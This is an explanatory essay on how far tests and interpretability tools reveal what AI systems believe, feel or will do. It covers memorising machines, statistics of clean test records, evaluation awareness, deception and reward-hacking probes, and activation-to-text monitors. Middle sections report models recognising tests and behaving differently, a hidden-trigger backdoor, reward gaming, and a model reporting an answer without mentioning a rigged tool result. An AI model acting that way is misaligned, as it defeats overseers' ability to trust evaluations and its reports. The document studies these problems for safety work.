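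The table-lookup machine can give good advice about umbrellas to someone who mentioned rain ten minutes earlier. But "It's raining" and "It's pouring" lead to separate parts of its list, and no single state is common to all the conversations about rain. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) includes an example that suggests how to add such a state. Suppose a person types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. The list needs separate conversations for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer could merge them by giving the machine a storage location for the name. The machine would then no longer be a pure list, and the location would be a good candidate for a vehicle with the person's name as its content.

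### How long the list would have to be

A memorizing machine's list of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimates that speech carries about 16.7 bits per second, based on 200 words a minute at five bits a word. That makes about 2^(16.7t) different conversations lasting *t* seconds, and each extra second multiplies the number by about 100,000.

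| Length of conversation | Conversations on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 100,000 |
| 5 seconds | about 10²⁵ |
| 1 minute | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 1 hour | about 10¹⁸⁰⁶² |

A ball of storage one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would hold enough for only 5.6 seconds of conversation. Shieber also considered a store with one bit in every cube whose sides are one Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Even that store could cover only about 27 seconds, because a signal could not cross a larger one before the conversation ended.

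Block knew that the list was impractically long. He considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, and replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a fair reply for his purpose, but someone studying what is inside an actual system can rule out the full list. If the system talks sensibly for an hour about whatever people bring up, it must use some of the same internal parts in many different conversations.

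Block suspected that a shorter list and a bag of tricks might be enough to imitate an ordinary, easily distracted person. McDermott answers that inventing the tricks would be AI research. He also doubts that the full list would be unintelligent, because someone might produce it automatically by taking a program that models a mind and computing all its answers in advance. He would grant the list whatever mental states he granted the program. His argument doesn't make the list more feasible to build, but it does make it harder to say what the list lacks.

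A list of ten thousand test answers, each a thousand characters long, takes up only about 10 megabytes. A model trained on the questions might have memorised the answers, in which case a perfect score would be poor evidence of how it handles similar questions.

New questions expose memorisation quickly. There are about 8 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, so a system that had memorised a million of them could answer only about one in 8,000 from memory. A system that gets ten randomly chosen sums right almost certainly has a general method of adding, although the answers do not show which one.

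### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a system passes *n* tests without a failure, and that the tests are independent random samples of how people will use it. If the system's failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails each test independently with probability *p*, it passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a record of *n* passes and no failures supports a failure rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 3,000 passed tests, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. A system that failed this often would fail about 1,000 times a day if people used it a million times a day.

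Researchers who monitor drug safety apply the same rule to trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that a drug may still cause a side effect that nobody suffered during a trial.

The rule is unreliable if failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, λ, which is the chance that another failure follows a failure. The chance of a clean record is then

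(1 − p)(1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals *p*, a failure doesn't make the next one more likely, and the formula reduces to the simple one. Software that fails on one demand in 100 overall has about a one in 12 trillion chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row if its failures are independent. If they come in runs averaging 1,000 failures (λ = 0.999), the chance is 96%. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

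Tests of AI systems can easily be too similar to count separately, so passing a thousand rewordings of one question may be closer to passing one test than a thousand.

### Equal scores, different networks

The limit of 3/*n* also applies only to inputs like those in the tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much networks with equal test scores can differ on other inputs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs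 had little or no correlation with its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The lower average shows only that pixelated pictures are hard, but the wider spread suggests that the copies had learned different ways of recognising the same photographs, which the ordinary test did not distinguish. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on such a test. More training data did not remove the problem. Thirty versions of a larger network, first trained on far more images, scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs with the same tiny spread. When the team altered the contrast, the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points.

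The team also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. The team then tested them on sentences in which the pronoun could refer to someone described by their profession, and the rest of the sentence made the right answer clear. For each version, the team measured how far the pronoun's gender swayed the answer towards or away from the profession, and compared this with the share of workers in each profession who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on stereotypes much more than others.

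Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more in performance when the photographs came from an unfamiliar type of camera.

Later experiments, such as Nielsen and colleagues' work on bird classifiers, found that networks with similar scores can differ internally as well.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in nine models, using 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) revised the method and applied it to 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5.

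Needham's team found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on tasks where a model acts as an agent. Li and colleagues found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model they tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, scored highest.

These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how well models do so unprompted, provided the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. In one comparison, every model rated real conversations as less test-like when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, and the identity of the writer accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings.

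Models also raise the possibility of a test without being asked. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in the model's internal activity in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

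In 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results from a set of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic explained that the model had often said it was being tested, and had probably also recognised tests without saying so. The company therefore did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

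Recognition matters because the 3/*n* rule treats tests as samples of ordinary use. Suppose a model fails in one out of 100 conversations that it classifies as real, but never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all, however many there are. If it misclassifies one test in ten as real, only about 300 of 3,000 tests could reveal the problem. Passing all 3,000 would then limit its failure rate in conversations it classifies as real to about 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 1,000. In the cryptography argument's terms, D is close to zero for an interpretation that is wrong only about what the model does outside tests.

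Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed a model's internal features for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. The speaker considers this consistent with test recognition having improved the model's behaviour, but says that questions about the cause remain.

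A model that believes it is being tested may also behave worse, because it expects its actions to have no real consequences. This may partly explain the Claude Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its report on the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing the uncertainty such incidents created.

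Someone could also train a model to behave differently when a hidden trigger appears, and tests without the trigger would not reveal this.

### Evidence from use and training

Records of real use are a better sample of future use than tests are. Three million uses without a failure would support a failure rate below one in a million, if the uses are independent, conditions stay the same and someone would have noticed each failure. The last condition is hard to meet for failures such as convincing lies.

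A developer cannot collect such records before releasing a model, but can use conversations that people had with earlier models. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed replacing the last reply in a real conversation with one written by the new model. Li and colleagues found that even replacing the last nine messages did not remove the original writer's effect on how test-like a conversation seemed. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family where possible.

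Varied tests can rule out particular rivals that ordinary tests miss. Pixelated photographs revealed differences between classifiers that ordinary photographs did not, and sentences about professions did the same for the versions of BERT. Whoever designs such a test must first think of the relevant difference. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing each kind of behaviour that a model needs in use, as well as its average accuracy.

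What we know about how a system was made affects how much a clean test record should reassure us. Salako and Zhao's method combines test results with earlier evidence, such as analysis of the code or the performance of similar systems. Suppose a system either never fails or has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on each use. After 3,000 clean tests, an assessor who began 90% sure that it never fails should be more than 99% sure, while one who began 10% sure should be about 69% sure.

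The evidence from training is seldom enough to predict exactly what one network will do. Results from the 50 image classifiers suggest that another copy would probably get between 15% and 25% of the pixelated photographs right, but they don't show where in that range it would fall.

Training records can show whether a model has become more likely to recognise tests. Li and colleagues report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. If its behaviour improved over the same period, some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

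## Reading beliefs and feelings in present AI systems

If developers could read a model's beliefs directly, they would not have to guess from its behaviour whether it had recognised a test. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a research goal of building tools that describe a system's propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as belief, desire or subjective probability, towards a proposition such as "It is hot outside".

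Reading a model's beliefs and feelings requires more than finding concepts inside it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition is not enough, because a model that represents a war starting may believe that one has started, want one to start, or be supposing one for the sake of argument.

### Thought logging

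Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system. It would take in another system's weights, activations and history, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and list that system's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

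A complete log might be infinite, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only the active attitudes, or the most important ones. He assesses four existing methods, partly by whether they rely on what causes an internal state (information) or on what the state causes (use).

| Method | What researchers do | Evidence | Main weakness for a log |
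|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Corrupt activations, then restore some to see which bring the answer back | Use | Covers one chosen fact at a time |
| Probes | Train a classifier to read a chosen fact from activations | Mostly information | Needs examples whose truth is already known |
| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite activations as a few active features out of millions | Both | Finds concepts more easily than propositions |
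| Chain of thought | Read the reasoning that the model writes | The model's own words | Often inaccurate and incomplete |

The best-known use of causal tracing shows how hard it is to establish that a model has a belief. Kevin Meng and colleagues located the activations that led a language model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they edited the model to answer "Rome", it also began advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This advice suggests a new belief, but when later researchers gave a model edited in this way the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit may have changed what the model associates with one phrase rather than what it takes to be true about the tower.

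Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to a log in 2024. They trained one probe to find people's names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. Together the probes could produce entries such as "Greg lives in Italy". The probes could find only the kinds of fact the team had chosen in advance, and they did not detect goals.

### Whether there is one log to find

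*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, objects that there may be no unique list of thoughts to log. Philosophers in Davidson's tradition hold that a system's beliefs and desires are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If they are right, several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of the system, and the log will then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract proposes either rejecting this view of attitudes or justifying constraints strict enough to leave only one set.

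Chalmers mostly takes the first approach. He expects a theory of content to determine a system's attitudes from its computations and environment, based on both information and use. But he grants that nobody has a complete theory yet. He also says that information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use often leaves a state's content indeterminate.

He also has a partial answer of the second kind. He expects any system with beliefs and desires to act in ways it believes will bring about what it wants, because this is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are. This principle excludes an agent that wants one thing and reliably does the opposite, but not an equally absurd agent that wanted everything it did, including its mistakes. To exclude the second agent, a logger would need internal evidence, such as a single goal state that stays active while the system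 tries one plan, fails and tries another.

A more modest reply is to log only what all the good interpretations have in common, as McCarthy proposed for beliefs. In the chess example, the log would probably include the preference for moving the queen. It might not include the 80% figure, since a lower probability combined with a higher value for winning can lead to the same choices, as it did for the employee waiting to hear about her pay. Such a log would still be useful for predicting what the program will do next. It would be less useful for finding out whether a model acted recklessly or from a mistaken belief, because the interpretations differ on that question.

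### Probes for truth

Researchers trying to read a model's internal states have worked most on whether it takes a given statement to be true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on language models' activations for true and false statements. The probes classified new statements correctly 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested such probes on negated statements. Probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" often did little better than guessing on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in general.

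Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They found two relevant directions in the activation spaces of several models. One separates true statements from false ones in every case, while the other does so for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. In simplified form, the part of the activation that matters is

a = t**g** + tn**p**

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, n is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and **g** and **p** are the two directions. Suppose that they are perpendicular and each have length 1. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn the sum **g** + **p**, and the score it gives a statement is

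a · (**g** + **p**) = t(1 + n)

The score is 2 or −2 for affirmative statements, which perfectly separates the true ones from the false ones, but it is always 0 for negated statements. Testing a few negated statements is enough to reveal this problem, which more affirmative statements would never have revealed.

Levinstein and Herrmann also criticised a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labelled examples. It searches for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, with a high probability for one of the two. A probe that tracks truth can meet both requirements, but so can one that tracks whether most people would agree with the statement. The method also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because swapping the ends satisfies both requirements equally well. Sloman's exchange of true and false therefore arises in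 a working tool, and researchers need outside information to resolve it.

In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling an internal state a belief, each a matter of degree. The state should be accurate on subjects the model can be expected to know about. It should be coherent, so that it does not represent both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform across subjects, working for chemistry as well as geography. And the model should use it, so that changing the state changes what the model does.

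Negation is a test of coherence and uniformity. The Eiffel Tower edit met the standard of use but did not clearly meet the others. Accuracy is more debatable as a requirement. Yetman argues that representation in general does not require success, because someone who always aligns a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. Belief may require accuracy, however, because if a state were wrong about nearly everything, we would have little reason to call it the model's belief instead of, say, its record of common errors.

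Newer probes work better on narrower tasks. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained linear probes on a large Llama model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still didn't consider this a robust defence. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and used it to detect cheating in real time.

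A monitor can rely on such a signal whatever it represents, but the claim that the model knows it is cheating needs more evidence. The signal might represent "I am cheating", "this task can be cheated" or "this is the kind of text in which people cheat". Cases in which a model notices a loophole and doesn't use it would help distinguish the first possibility from the second. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn generally about what researchers can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

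More elaborate methods have not made simple probes obsolete. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, maps of a model's features generally did no better than simpler methods at detecting lies, and different teams mapping the same model reported different results.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can answer only the question that its designers thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that produces a free description instead. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the reconstructor, R, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average error

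‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The finished tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations from the text alone.

A low error doesn't guarantee that the text is true. If V swapped "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote, and R swapped them back, the error would be the same. The word swap comes from Putnam, and Anderson's mimic worked the same way. The team acknowledges that nothing in the training goal requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The text is in English because both parts first train on summaries of ordinary text, and a penalty during later training discourages V from drifting away from readable English.

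The text therefore needs checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several methods, first testing whether it contained a private code. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meanings.

They also compared the tool's claims with the input the model read, and many were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. But these checks cover only claims about the input, so they don't show how often the tool is right about what a model thinks of the input.

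In one of the team's cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculating tool for a sum whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. It might have been deceiving the user about the tool's result, or it might simply have trusted its own arithmetic. The verbaliser's text referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, and the text alone left both explanations open. A separate method traced the answer mainly to a calculation that the model had made before it called the tool. The team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

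Editing the tool's descriptions of activations allows a more direct test. In one experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, while a line of code in the instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit changed which numbers the model chose, so it did more than supply a word for the model to repeat. Supplying a word may be all that happened when the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a rhyme and the model then rhymed with "mouse" about half the time. In the number experiment, the model used the edited state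 as one would expect if it represented a reward for even numbers.

Checking whether a model privately suspects it is being tested is harder, because nobody can observe the suspicion independently. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the tool found such suspicion in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, although Claude Opus 4.6 almost never expressed it in most of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it in only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic. The measure also fell when they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic. We should see this whether the tool detects suspicion or merely detects that a scenario reads like a test. An edit like the one from "reward" to "penalty" could help tell these apart. If changing "test" to "real" in the description changed what the model did, the state would be functioning as a belief.

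These tools are becoming more important because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in writing. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. In December 2026 the team judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits how often the translations contain invented details.

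### Signs of feeling

Evidence about feelings is weaker still. Hermit crabs leave their shells to escape electric shocks, but they tolerate more before leaving a kind of shell they prefer. This suggests that they weigh something like pain against the value of the shell, and nobody taught them to behave as if they did. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that the same kind of evidence counts for much less in a language model, because its training text is full of people describing pain, bargaining over it and begging for it to stop. A model trained to continue such text will reproduce these signs whether or not it feels anything, which Birch calls the gaming problem.

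In 2024 a team that included Birch gave language models a game in which some options earned points but came with a stated amount of pain. Several models gave up points once the prompt described the pain as severe enough. A system might do this because it felt pain, or only because it had learned how people write about such choices. This possibility of imitation, known as the gaming problem, removes the usual evidence that models have feelings, but it is not evidence that they lack them. Birch prefers to look for design features that theories of consciousness connect with feeling and that a model could not pick up by imitating text.

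Evidence from inside a model can also be ambiguous. Chalmers mentions a sparse autoencoder that found a feature for sadness in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. The feature might represent the sadness of a character in a story, the sadness of the user, or a state of the model itself. Training favours representing the first two, because they help the model predict text. Similarly, Chalmers notes that a feature for sycophancy might correspond to the concept of flattery or just to a tendency to flatter. To support the third reading of the sadness feature, researchers would need to find a state that tracks the model's own circumstances even when nobody in the text is sad, and that affects more than its choice of words. Even then, Chalmers thinks that logging conscious states would require a scientific theory of how computation gives rise to consciousness, though logging beliefs may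 not.

### Weighing rival minds

Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, proposes a way to proceed without choosing a single reading. He thinks that physics is all there is, and that consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems, much as we call some arrangements of matter tables. A system *p* can count as many different computations, depending on the interpretation *i*. He gives each interpretation a weight *w*, gives each computation *c* a moral value V, and adds up the results:

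value of p = Σ V(c(p, i)) · w(p, i, c)

An interpretation's weight depends on how simple it is and how well it fits. One option is to make the weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the physical states into the computation. An interpretation that takes ten more bits to specify then gets about a thousandth of the weight. Interpreting a wall as a suffering brain would get almost no weight, because the translation program would have to contain nearly all the detail of the brain.

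Fit also requires that the system would have followed the computation's other branches if its input had been different. Chalmers used this requirement against Putnam's rock, but Tomasik is reluctant to insist on it. Suppose a program is conscious when it runs on a certain input, and we delete every branch that input doesn't use. The shorter program carries out almost the same operations on that input, so it would be odd if deleting code that never ran made it less conscious.

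Tomasik sees two problems with his own proposal. Simplicity favours trivial computations, because any object can be read as a machine with one state before noon and another after it. If such machines had even a tiny moral value, their number might make them outweigh all the people and animals in the world. The other problem arises if we treat the weights as probabilities and use Bayes' theorem:

P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) · P(c, i)

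The last term favours simple readings, and the one before it favours readings that predict the system's physical states in detail. Given enough data, the favoured reading may be the laws of physics, which contain no reference to minds. So the formula doesn't determine the level of description, and someone has to decide beforehand to look for things like goals and aversions.

### Could good and bad feelings be exchanged?

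One of Tomasik's examples shows what simplicity and fit can settle. A learning machine takes an action three times, receives rewards stored as 0011, 0110 and 0111, and keeps taking the action. After three more rewards, stored as 1111, 1011 and 1000, it stops. The first two columns of readings below are Tomasik's, and the other two come from reversing and shifting the rewards, as in the work on inferring preferences.

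| Stored reward | Signed | Unsigned | Reversed | Raised by 9 | What the machine does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 12 | |
| 0110 | 6 | 6 | −6 | 15 | |
| 0111 | 7 | 7 | −7 | 16 | Continues |
| 1111 | −1 | 15 | 1 | 8 | |
| 1011 | −5 | 11 | 5 | 4 | |
| 1000 | −8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | Stops |

The machine's behaviour makes good sense if we read its stored numbers as signed, a standard format for storing negative numbers. On the unsigned reading, the machine stopped taking the action just when the rewards improved, which would need further explanation.

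The reversed reading, on which the machine seeks punishment and avoids reward, is harder to dismiss. A preference for simpler explanations gives little reason to reject it, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account of a person.

Functional role counts more strongly against the reversal. If a good state just is one that leads a system to repeat what produced it, then the "punishments" that the machine seeks are really rewards, and the reversal changes only the notation. Which physical signal plays which role can still vary. Tomasik notes that some researchers think bursts of dopamine in the brain signal better results than expected and bursts of serotonin signal worse ones, but that the roles could have been swapped. A chemical signals good or bad news because of its effects on learning and action.

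This answer depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Someone who thinks a feeling is more than its role can accept every fact about the machine's learning and still ask whether it enjoys what it seeks. For that person, role is evidence about feeling, perhaps good evidence in animals, but it cannot rule out the exchange.

Role also leaves open where the zero point between good and bad lies. Raising every reward by 9 makes them all positive, and the machine behaves identically if it now compares each reward with 9 instead of 0. The last three rewards, which were bad on the original scale, then count as good, but less good than the others. The machine may switch from repeating an action to avoiding it only because something else seemed preferable, as when people leave an enjoyable party for a better one, so the switch may not mark the zero point. The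 zero point matters for welfare because creating a system that suffers is very different from creating one that only enjoys itself to different degrees.

Rewards changed a language model's weights during training, but the model normally receives none while it answers a user. An interpreter would first have to find an internal state that plays a part similar to reward in the model's moment-to-moment behaviour. The experiment with odd and even numbers did not find one. It altered what the model took to earn a reward, which is closer to a belief than to a feeling.

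Tomasik concludes that the values in his formula express an ethical judgement about which processes matter, and that no deeper fact could show them to be wrong. Sloman similarly thought that once we understand how a machine works and what it can do, the only question left is the ethical one of whether to treat it as a being with a mind. Birch disagrees, because he thinks a system either is or isn't sentient and that we may be wrong about which. But he thinks people have to decide on precautions before anyone knows.
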